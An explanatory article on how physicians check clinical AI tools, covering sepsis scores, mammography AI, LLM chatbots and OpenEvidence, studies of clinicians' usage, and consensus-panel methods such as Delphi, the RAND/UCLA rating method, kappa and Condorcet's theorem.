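# Clinical AI advice and the physicians who check it

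## What are clinical AI tools, and where do physicians check them?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient and leaves the decision to them. An older form is the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer forms use artificial intelligence (AI). Some estimate a patient's risk of developing a dangerous condition, some mark suspicious areas on scans, and a fast-growing group answers medical questions in ordinary language. This last group runs on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text.

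All of these tools make mistakes, and medicine relies on physicians to find them in two places. Panels of physicians judge how well a tool does on test cases, and the physician treating a patient checks what the tool recommends for that patient. Panelists and treating physicians have different information and can catch different mistakes.

### The main kinds of tool

The simplest output is a number. Epic Systems' electronic health record had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Several risk scores are built into the record, including one for readmission within 30 days and one for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The sepsis software produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs and medication,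 among other data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the current version in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using that version. The researchers set the alert threshold at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Of the hospital visits that crossed it, 13% to 26% involved sepsis, so most of the flags were false alarms.

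Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on a scan. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, includes mammograms of a 71-year-old woman on which a computer system has outlined a cancer and scored how suspicious it looks. Such software can also sort scans by risk. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants, it sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such trials, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%.

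Clinicians ask general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about patients, although these tools weren't built specifically for medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of LLMs on cases drawn from questions that physicians had sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer, and wanted to continue treatment with it. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medication. Both answers were fluent and specific, and a physician who asked only one chatbot would not see the conflicting recommendation.

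A retrieval-based tool first searches medical papers or guidelines and then writes an answer with citations. One such tool, OpenEvidence, answers from a curated set of sources, as the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* explains. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* put its monthly users at 703,265 in June 2026. Physicians can check the citations, but the tool can still misread a real paper or apply it to a patient it does not fit. An editorial in the medical journal *JAMA* gave that warning in October 2026, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the site iamedicale. Many clinicians use general and specialised models side by side, as Spichak reported for JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals.

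With a chatbot, the physician chooses which facts about the patient to type in. A tool built into the electronic record reads the chart directly. Epic's risk scores already work this way, and an LLM can add written advice. *Large Language Models in Action* describes a proof of concept in which researchers had an LLM review the records of seven patients in an infectious disease unit and recommend care in line with guidelines.

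Other systems draft text for the clinician to approve. Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and write the note, and messaging tools propose a reply to a patient. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, sees these tools as changing the clinician's job from making decisions to reviewing what AI has produced. A draft note can also contain clinical judgments. One OpenEvidence feature writes the reasoning behind a medical decision into the note, according to datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*.

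### One claim or many

In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, and overriding it may delay cancer treatment and expose the doctor to a lawsuit. But the doctor at least knows what the disagreement is about and can look at the nodule again.

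A physician has to check several parts of an LLM's answer to a treatment question, rather than a single spot. The answer may recommend tests, a drug with a dose and a duration, a referral, and things to tell the patient. Each recommendation may be right or wrong, and the answer may also leave out actions the patient needs. Wu and colleagues listed the plausible actions, good and bad, for their 100 cases and found 4,249, or about 42 per case.

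An AI tool's answer can contain an *error of commission* (recommending something the clinician should not do), an *error of omission* (failing to recommend something the clinician should do), or both. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed an LLM's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. They found incorrect content in three explanations and important information missing from six. Although 95% of the recommendations were consistent with the guidelines, the physicians agreed with only 65%.

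Physicians can catch errors of commission by checking what is on the screen, but to catch errors of omission they have to know independently what a full answer would contain. Risk scores have a similar problem. At the threshold in Wong and colleagues' study, four in ten sepsis cases set off no alert before the sepsis began, so physicians had no alert to review before then.

LLMs also produce *hallucinations*, fluent statements that are false or have no basis in the sources. *Large Language Models in Action* describes an infectious disease unit where the LLM reported pressure ulcers in two of the seven patients, though none of the seven had any on record. It then recommended the correct dressings for the stage of ulcer it had reported. A physician would have had to check the chart to find the mistake, because the dressings matched the guideline.

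Whether a physician goes back to the chart depends partly on *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's wrong output without checking it closely enough to catch the error. AHRQ links this bias particularly to time pressure and heavy workloads. Hospitals often bring in AI tools to lighten those workloads, but careful checking uses up some of the time saved.

### The panel and the physician at the bedside

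To score a tool, researchers need an answer they can treat as correct, called the *reference standard*. A biopsy can usually provide one for a suspicious area on a mammogram. Sepsis is less clear-cut. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having it when treatment records indicated a suspected infection and a score for organ function worsened by a set amount. Other definitions exist, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* compares the Epic model against more than one of them.

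There is rarely a test that can show whether a treatment plan is sound. Two sound plans may differ, and a patient may recover despite a bad one. Researchers therefore use a *consensus panel*, a group of physicians whose combined judgment serves as the reference standard. The panel works in advance on written cases, or *vignettes*. In the study by Wu and colleagues, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every listed action in a case without seeing each other's ratings. Such ratings yield a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one case that researchers can use to score answers from any number of tools. The panelists have time and expertise, but they know nothing about the patient whom the tool's next answer will affect.

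Physicians at the point of care know the patient and can ask another question or order a blood test, but they have no rubric and often no colleague to compare notes with. They may also have consulted the tool because the question was outside their specialty, in which case they are checking an answer they did not know themselves.

Regulators nonetheless rely on this second check, which they call "clinician in the loop". According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, it works only if the reviewing clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A panel's work cannot make up for the lack of these. A hospital can learn from a panel's scores how often a tool is wrong across many cases, but a doctor still has to check whether it is wrong in the case at hand.

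### A urinary infection, checked twice

A 30-year-old woman has had burning and frequent urination for two days. She has no fever, pain in her side, vaginal discharge or known kidney disease, and she is not pregnant. This is an uncomplicated urinary tract infection, or cystitis, which means it has not spread beyond the bladder. Under the European Association of Urology's guideline, EAU (2026), a doctor can diagnose it from that history alone. One of the first-line treatments is the antibiotic nitrofurantoin, for example 100 mg twice a day for five days.

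Wu and colleagues use a simplified case of this kind to explain their rubric. Appropriate actions include a urine test, a guideline-supported antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Inappropriate ones include advanced imaging, opioids for the pain and a referral to the emergency room. Suppose three tools answer the question.

One recommends the urine test and five days of nitrofurantoin, and tells the patient to return if she develops a fever or pain in her side, or if the symptoms do not clear up. This answer is correct under the rubric.

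Another gives the same plan but adds ciprofloxacin in case the infection has reached the kidneys. Ciprofloxacin is a fluoroquinolone. Antibiotics in this group can have disabling, long-lasting side effects, and the EAU strongly recommends against using them for cystitis. Adding it is an error of commission in an otherwise good plan.

The last tool recommends only the urine test and the nitrofurantoin. Its answer is correct but includes no advice on when to return. If the infection spreads to the patient's kidneys, she may not realise that a fever is a reason to come back quickly, and she may lose days of treatment. A panel with return advice on its list will count this as an error of omission.

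Even in this easy case, the marks depend partly on which guideline the panel follows. *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections* (Cantón, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares guidelines that recommend five days of nitrofurantoin in Europe and the United States but three in the United Kingdom. Under Wu and colleagues' scoring, the right drug for a different duration earns half credit, so an answer that follows the UK guideline could lose marks on a rubric that lists only five days. The urine test is also debatable, since the EAU finds that it adds very little when the symptoms are typical. One remedy is to keep a separate standard for each country, as in *GP or ChatGPT?*, which compares antibiotic advice with national guidelines from the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Norway.

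In the clinic, any of these answers might reach a doctor who has a few minutes and no rubric. The ciprofloxacin is on the screen, so a doctor who reads to the end and knows the guideline can remove it. A doctor who sees that the opening lines are right and approves the rest unread has fallen into automation bias. The missing return advice is harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. A family doctor who sees this infection every week will probably add the advice out of habit, but a doctor treating an unfamiliar disease may have no such habit.

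The doctor can also catch a problem that the panel could not. If the woman has serious kidney disease that nobody mentioned in the question to the tool, the answer that did best against the rubric, nitrofurantoin, would be the wrong treatment for her. The EAU rules out the drug when the estimated kidney filtration rate is below 30 mL/min/1.73 m², because it builds up in the body, causes more side effects and reaches the urine less well. The doctor would have to look at her blood results to find the kidney disease.

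## How do clinicians use AI recommendations in practice?

The largest record of what clinicians ask an AI tool comes from OpenEvidence. In October 2026, *JAMA* published an analysis of it by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, led from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital. The analysis covered about 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States, who had sent the tool some 270 million queries since January 2024. Monthly users rose from 355 at the start of that period to 703,265 by June 2026. In Harvard Medical School's account of the study, Jena said that electronic health records spread much more slowly and that their adoption sped up only after government regulation.

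Clinicians can easily sign up for OpenEvidence with the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. The service is free because drug and device companies pay to advertise on it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Jeannot reports in *OpenEvidence* that 90% of users return from one month to the next.

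### Who asks, and what they ask

Of the 952,008 clinicians in Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 556,200 were physicians, but nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked more questions per month. Among physicians, the heaviest users were early in their careers. Those within ten years of graduation accounted for 2.54 times as much use as their share of the workforce would predict, and residents and fellows, who are still in training, accounted for 1.84 times as much.

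Clinical decision making accounted for 51.9% of queries. Questions about treatment and management made up 33.1%, and questions about diagnosis 13.9%. Patel and colleagues used an LLM to sort the queries, so the exact shares depend on how it separated the categories. Boing Boing reports that in May 2026 Jena, then working with a smaller set of 90 million queries, put clinical decisions at about 60%. Still, treatment questions outnumber diagnosis questions by enough that a somewhat different sorting would be unlikely to reverse the order.

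Most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam-style questions. Jeannot concludes in *OpenEvidence* that the reliability of these tools on treatments and doses is still largely unknown. Wu and colleagues scored lists of actions to take or avoid, which is closer to what clinicians ask.

Patel and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were accurate or how they affected patients. When a doctor asks about the dose of a blood thinner, the log records her question but not whether the answer was right, whether she prescribed that dose, or whether she would have prescribed it anyway. To find that out, researchers would have to follow her decisions and compare them with those of doctors who did not have the tool. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to it, though these ties matter less for a count of queries than they would for an evaluation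 of the answers.

### Questions outside the asker's specialty

Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own. Nonalgorithmic reports that such questions made up 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share and 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest. The 88% probably overstates how often emergency physicians asked about unfamiliar subjects, because they routinely treat heart attacks, fractures and overdoses, and questions about these could count as cardiology, orthopedics or toxicology.

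A physician's own knowledge is the quickest check on an AI's answer. Suppose an orthopedic surgeon asks an AI how to manage a patient's diabetes drugs before a hip replacement, and the answer gives the wrong day for stopping one of them. An endocrinologist would probably notice at once. The surgeon asked because she did not know, so she would have to open the cited guideline or call a colleague to find the mistake.

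The surgeon also has more to gain from asking than the endocrinologist does. Nonalgorithmic makes the point that a consultation helps most outside a clinician's specialty, where the clinician is also least able to recognise a wrong answer. Without the tool, the surgeon might have searched the literature by hand or relied on what she remembered from training, and the result could have been worse than the AI's answer. A high share of out-of-specialty questions is therefore not a sign of misuse, but it does mean that the physician checking the answer often has no special expertise in the question.

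Many of these physicians have also practiced for only a few years. The usage data cannot show whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or spare them the effort that would develop their clinical reasoning, a question raised in the editorial *JAMA* published with the study.

### What surveys count as use

Logs from one company don't include people who use a different tool. Surveys can cover all tools, but their results depend heavily on the definition of use.

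The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US physicians, surveyed 1,692 of them in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% had brought at least one of 17 listed uses of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The 2024 list had 15 uses, so the longer list may account for a little of the rise. The 72% is a better measure of use than the figure in the AMA's headline, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. The headline figure comes from the 81% who reported what the survey report calls "awareness or use", which includes another 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

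These were the most common uses in the AMA survey:

| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
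| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The 72% includes physicians who use AI only for billing codes as well as those who ask it which drug to give. Summarizing research, in the first row, is the use closest to what OpenEvidence does, and its share tripled in two years to 39%. That is still well below the two-thirds of US physicians who use OpenEvidence, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Part of the gap may come from how use is defined, since a doctor who has tried a tool a few times can count as a user without thinking of it as part of her practice.

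Doximity, an online network for physicians, reported in March 2026 that 74% of physicians used AI daily and 40% several times a day, according to EMARKETER. The daily figure is higher than the share of physicians who reported using AI at all in another survey from the same winter, probably because the two surveys reached different physicians or counted different things. Doximity also has a commercial interest, because it makes its own clinical AI tool, DoxGPT.

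*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* surveyed the hospitalists (clinicians who look after patients admitted to a hospital) at one large academic medical center in August and September 2025. Of the 70 approached, 54 replied, and 36 of those used AI in their clinical work. The researchers had expected less experienced hospitalists to use it more. Among those with up to six years of practice, 69% used AI, compared with 61% of the rest, but this gap could easily be chance in a group this small. The OpenEvidence data, which cover hundreds of thousands of physicians, are much better evidence that younger doctors use these tools more.

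### After the answer appears

After an AI tool answers a question, a clinician may read the whole answer or only the first lines. She may open a citation, ask a follow-up question, try another tool, edit the text, or close the window and do what she had already planned. Researchers know far less about these steps than about how many questions clinicians ask. Nonalgorithmic notes that studies of clinical AI rarely measure how often clinicians check an answer against a source or their own reasoning, or whether they keep checking as their trust in the tool grows.

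One general practitioner told Sermo, a network for physicians, that they use OpenEvidence frequently and verify the information "if I am suspicious". A single remark is little evidence of how common this habit is. Checking only suspicious answers saves a busy doctor time, but it misses wrong answers that look right, and more of them will look right when the question is outside the doctor's specialty.

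Some evidence on follow-up questions comes from a European university hospital that built an LLM assistant into its electronic records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot in which 28 physicians held 482 conversations of more than one turn. They mostly asked the assistant to summarise records, find information and draft notes. The hospital then opened it to all staff, and 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations over five months. That is about 17 conversations per physician per month in the pilot and about 3 per user per month afterwards, although people who joined late bring the second average down. More than half of the clinicians still used the assistant at least weekly.

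Users also gave less feedback once the assistant became routine. A hospital that relies on clinicians to report bad answers may therefore hear about fewer of them just as more people come to depend on the tool. Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring for this reason.

A doctor who doubts an AI tool's answer can put the same question to a second tool. For Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), physicians put their own clinical questions to both DoxGPT and another tool, such as OpenEvidence or ChatGPT, and compared the answers. In 67% of 1,315 comparisons, they rated the answer they preferred as nearly the same as the other or only a bit better. Doximity attributes the similarity to the tools' comparable language models. If that is right, two tools may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two physicians who worked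 separately.

When AI drafts a note or message, the clinician's next step is to edit it. Software can record every change, but if a draft goes out unedited, the record doesn't show whether the clinician read it carefully and found nothing to correct or didn't read it.

Clinicians can also dismiss the advice. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies of AI that predicts risks. Only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Six reported usage rates, from 45% to 89% of eligible cases, and 32 reported only technical performance. Without knowing which alerts were right, it is hard to say whether an override rate of 38% is too high. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, most alerts were false alarms, which clinicians would have been right to dismiss.

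### When clinicians stop opening the tool

AI advice can help a patient only if someone reads it. Even in a randomised study that let physicians use any tool they liked, they used OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI for 19.8%, according to an OpenEvidence press release.

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports the results of an emergency department pilot of Shaked, a tool that combines several LLMs to support clinical decisions. The pilot was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. For four weeks, physicians in one unit of a large emergency department had access to the tool while a parallel unit worked as usual. The two units treated 1,138 patients in total. Physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, even though expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers found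 no adverse events.

Physicians also used the tool less as a shift went on, with the odds of opening it falling by 28% each hour. A physician with an even chance of opening it at one point in the shift would have about a 42% chance after one more hour and a 21% chance after four. The odds of use were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation. Yesil takes this as a sign that physicians saved the tool for complex decisions, where it was worth the effort.

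Yesil blames tiredness for the falling use. That fits the pattern within a shift, but it does not explain the decline from week to week unless the shifts were also getting longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, or physicians may have decided that they seldom learned anything from the tool. The usage figures don't show whether physicians skipped it when they already knew what it would recommend, and so lost little, or when they were about to make a mistake, and so deprived patients of a chance of better care.

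Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. The consultation cycle was 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the tool had no effect (P = 0.077). Low use may have hidden a real benefit, or the tool may have had none. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports more favorable figures from the tool's developers, who say Shaked has cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes at Rambam, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. Both accounts could be true, since these measures differ from total length of stay, but the pilot deserves more weight because it had a comparison unit.

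Many evaluations don't measure what happens to patients. Elsevier, a medical publisher, is working with 56 clinicians at four sites to test a version of its ClinicalKey AI that searches patients' charts. According to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026), the early results cover how useful the clinicians found it, but not yet patient outcomes.

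Clinicians' use of an AI tool can grow over time. Penda Health, which runs private primary care clinics in Kenya, introduced an LLM-based tool that works inside its electronic record. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 78,366 consultations at 16 of Penda's clinics between July and September 2024. Clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of these consultations, and use rose over the three months at nearly every clinic. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) combined the system's records with information from 42 staff members to find the reasons for such figures. Most were clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians.

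Use of the tool varied widely between clinics. By September, clinicians used it in 80.6% of consultations at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at the Umoja 2 clinic, although both clinics belonged to the same company and had the same software.

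## How do physicians form a consensus, and how is agreement measured?

Clinicians need something to judge an AI tool's answer against, and in medicine that is usually what other physicians agree on. This consensus can be a guideline or a panel verdict. A guideline is a published document in which a professional body recommends care for a whole class of patients, as the European Association of Urology does for cystitis. A panel verdict is the judgment of a few physicians on one case, or on one answer about that case.

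### Guidelines and panel verdicts

When a guideline covers the question, a reviewer can quickly check an AI answer by comparing its drug, dose and duration with the guideline's. Two reviewers using the same edition should reach the same result. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), an analysis of how physicians score AI answers, reports that Mutisya and colleagues suggest physicians may disagree more when they score answers by expert opinion instead of a guideline with a publication date.

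Advice can follow a guideline and still be wrong for a patient if details of the case make the standard advice unsuitable. A panel can take those details into account. In the study of breathing support described earlier, the critical care physicians disagreed with some recommendations that were consistent with guidelines.

Guidelines also don't cover every patient. They depend heavily on randomised trials, and *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) points out that trials often don't exist or lack the detail to cover the range of patients doctors see. Even a good trial's results may not apply well to ordinary practice, because researchers often run trials under ideal conditions (Brook, Chassin and colleagues, 1991, *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies*). One patient described in the manual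 has severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two diseased heart arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. A guideline may cover severe chest pain without covering that combination. If an AI tool recommends an operation for such a patient, the only available check may be to ask several physicians who know the field.

Panels also help to write guidelines. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, based guidelines on a panel's ratings of 2,332 situations in which a woman might have a hysterectomy. A national advisory panel then cut the guidelines to 102 situations. So when a guideline and a panel agree, they may not be independent evidence.

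### Voting and discussion

The simplest panel method is independent rating with a majority vote. Three physicians receive the same case and the same AI answer. Each marks the answer safe or unsafe without seeing the others' marks, and the label that at least two choose becomes the reference standard. The physicians don't have to meet, and a senior or forceful panelist can't sway the others.

When three physicians vote on a label without discussing the case, a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. The outvoted physician may be the only specialist on the panel, or the only one who noticed an abnormal blood result, but she cannot explain her reasoning to the others. Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares.

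In *adjudication* by discussion, raters score the cases separately, then talk through those on which they differ. This can help when one rater has missed a blood result. If they still cannot agree, another rater may decide. Discussion can also expose a vague scoring rule. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019), two of the researchers had to decide whether a physician's diagnosis matched the correct one, for instance whether an overactive parathyroid gland and a parathyroid tumour counted as the same answer. They scored sets of 100 cases, discussed their differences and refined the rules.

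Discussion helps most when panelists have different information. *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, a review of 15 studies, reports that physician groups diagnosed more accurately when researchers prompted them to pool all their information before deciding.

In a group discussion, people may give way for bad reasons. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, drew on two decades of psychology to list the problems of face-to-face groups. The person who talks most has a strong influence on the result, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the interests of individuals or the group rather than helping to solve the problem. Members also feel pressure to conform. If a junior doctor yields to a professor, the final label looks the same as one they both believed. Organisers can at least preserve evidence of the disagreement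 by recording every rating before the discussion starts.

### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets panelists learn from each other without meeting. Researchers at RAND developed it around 1950 for military forecasting, and Dalkey and Helmer published the first journal account of it, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Medicine has since become the field that uses it most, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023).

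A Delphi panel works like this:

1. The organisers send every panelist the same questions. In the classical version they first ask the panelists which issues to include.
2. Each panelist answers alone and explains the answer.
3. The organisers send back a summary of the group's answers and reasons, without names, so that panelists can compare their own answers with the rest.
4. Each panelist keeps or changes the original answer.
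5. The organisers repeat the cycle until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is over.
6. They calculate the group's answer, often as a median, and apply a rule for consensus. One such rule requires 75% of the ratings to lie above 7 on a nine-point scale.

Dalkey tested the method on students, with questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five alternated between answering by questionnaire and by discussion. The questionnaire group's median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7. Dalkey acknowledged that this difference could be due to chance. In another experiment, a second anonymous round improved the group's answer on 8 of 20 questions and worsened it on 4. The students then discussed the questions in small groups, which improved 9 answers and worsened 8.

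Those results favour anonymous rounds, but Dalkey's students were guessing at almanac facts. On a panel of physicians, one member has often read the chart more carefully than the rest or treated a similar patient the year before, so physicians probably stand to gain more from talking than the students did.

Anonymity removes the pressure of a professor's presence, but panelists still see where the majority stands and tend to move towards the middle of the group, whether or not the middle is right. Khodyakov and colleagues consider two or three rounds generally sufficient, and warn that extra rounds cause people to drop out and may lead dissenters to change their answers just to finish. The outcome also depends on whom the organisers invite and which statistical rule they choose for consensus. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable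 and scientifically unvalidated. Readers can judge a Delphi result better if the organisers publish the first-round ratings as well as the final ones, because panelists who started far apart and ended close together may have learned something or may just have given in to the majority.

### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

In the 1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) combined private ratings with a meeting to measure how often patients had procedures they did not need and how often they missed ones they needed. Fitch and colleagues describe the steps in their manual.

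The organisers review the research and write a list of patient situations, each defined by symptoms, medical history and test results. Past lists have ranged from about 200 situations for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. Each panelist works alone and rates the procedure from 1 to 9 in each situation. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, a 9 means the reverse, and a 5 means the two are about equal or the panelist cannot judge. Panelists ignore cost and assume an average patient who sees an average physician in an average hospital.

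The panel then meets for a day or two under a moderator. Each member has a sheet showing his or her own ratings beside the spread of everyone's. The members discuss the situations on which they differ, and sometimes find that they were picturing different patients, in which case they can split the situation in two. They then rate everything again individually, and the moderator does not push them to agree. Fitch and colleagues call "consensus method" a misleading name for this, because the aim is to detect whether experts agree.

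The organisers sort each situation by the median rating and by whether the panel disagreed:

| Result | Median rating | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 7 to 9 | No |
| Uncertain | 4 to 6 | Yes or no |
| Uncertain | Any | Yes |
| Inappropriate | 1 to 3 | No |

Under the RAND/UCLA rule, a panel of nine is in disagreement when at least three members rate a procedure from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. Suppose the ratings are 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, and five of the nine members favour the procedure, so it would pass a majority vote. But three members think it does more harm than good, so the rule classes it as uncertain.

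Counting ratings in bands can miss a split near the edge of a band. In one of the manual's examples, six of 12 panelists give ratings from 1 to 3 and the other six give ratings from 6 to 8. For a panel of 12 the rule requires four ratings at each end, and only two of these panelists went as high as 7, so the panel officially has no disagreement. Researchers in Madrid developed a formula that uses the spread instead. They take the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and call it disagreement if it is larger than

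2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from the middle of the gap to 5).

Here the percentiles are 2.3 and 6.0, a gap of 3.7. The midpoint is 4.15, which is 0.85 from 5, so the threshold is 3.63. The gap exceeds the threshold, so the panel disagrees.

The method lets panelists clear up misunderstandings without hiding real disagreement, but it cannot correct for a one-sided panel. Physicians who perform a procedure give it the highest ratings, followed by specialists in related fields and then primary care doctors. A panel of only surgeons might agree almost perfectly that an operation is appropriate when a mixed panel would be uncertain, so Fitch and colleagues recommend including several disciplines.

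Shekelle and colleagues randomly assigned experts to three parallel panels. The panels agreed well about procedures to restore blood flow to the heart but not well enough about hysterectomy, for which the evidence was much weaker. If this pattern is general, panels are least reproducible where evidence is weak, which is where doctors most need them. Another panel rated surgery to clear the neck arteries in 1984, when only one randomised trial existed. Six more trials over the next 14 years confirmed its ratings for 44 situations and refuted none. Those situations accounted for about 30% of the operations that surgeons performed, so the trials had not tested the ratings that applied to most operations.

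Wu and colleagues adapted the 1 to 9 scale to build the rubric described earlier.

### Kappa

Whichever method they use, researchers usually report how closely the panelists agreed before any discussion. The percentage of cases on which two raters agree is easy to understand but can flatter them. If nearly all the answers are safe, two physicians who mark almost everything "safe" will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. *Kappa* subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

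kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two physicians rate 100 AI answers:

| | Physician B: safe | Physician B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A: safe | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Physician A: unsafe | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.85. To find the chance agreement, imagine that each physician hands out the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" labels as before, but at random. Both would say "safe" on 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of answers and "unsafe" on 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%. Together that makes 78.1% after rounding, and

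kappa = (0.85 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31.

Random labelling would have produced 78 of the 85 agreements, so the physicians added only 7 out of a possible 22 or so. In the table, at least one physician called 20 of the answers unsafe, but both did so for only 5. If the panel is meant to find dangerous advice, those 20 answers matter much more than the 80 that both physicians passed.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the physicians again split 8 to 7 on 15 answers, but both say "safe" on 43 and "unsafe" on 42. They still agree on 85%, but chance agreement is now only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.70. Kappa alone therefore can't show that one pair of physicians is more careful than another if their test sets contained different shares of unsafe answers. Publishing the full table avoids this problem.

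Some versions of kappa measure agreement among more than two raters. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort scoring criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.43. For ratings on a scale, a weighted kappa counts ratings of 8 and 9 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 9.

No cut-off separates good agreement from bad, but some results from medicine give a sense of scale. Barnett and colleagues reached 0.70 when they matched diagnoses, and called it good. Borgohain and Mariathas report that researchers in the field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, considered 0.60 to 0.79 very good and anything under 0.20 unacceptable. Agreement on major depression was 0.28, which the researchers classed as questionable, and the two physicians in the example scored about the same.

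### What a vote adds

Physicians on a panel can agree and still be wrong, for example when they all learned the same outdated practice. The case for trusting a panel's majority over one physician rests on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter is more likely than not to be right and makes mistakes independently of the others. Then the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

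Suppose each physician is right 80% of the time. A panel of three deciding by majority vote is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. A panel of five is right 94.2% of the time. Under the same theorem, a larger panel is less accurate when each physician is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%.

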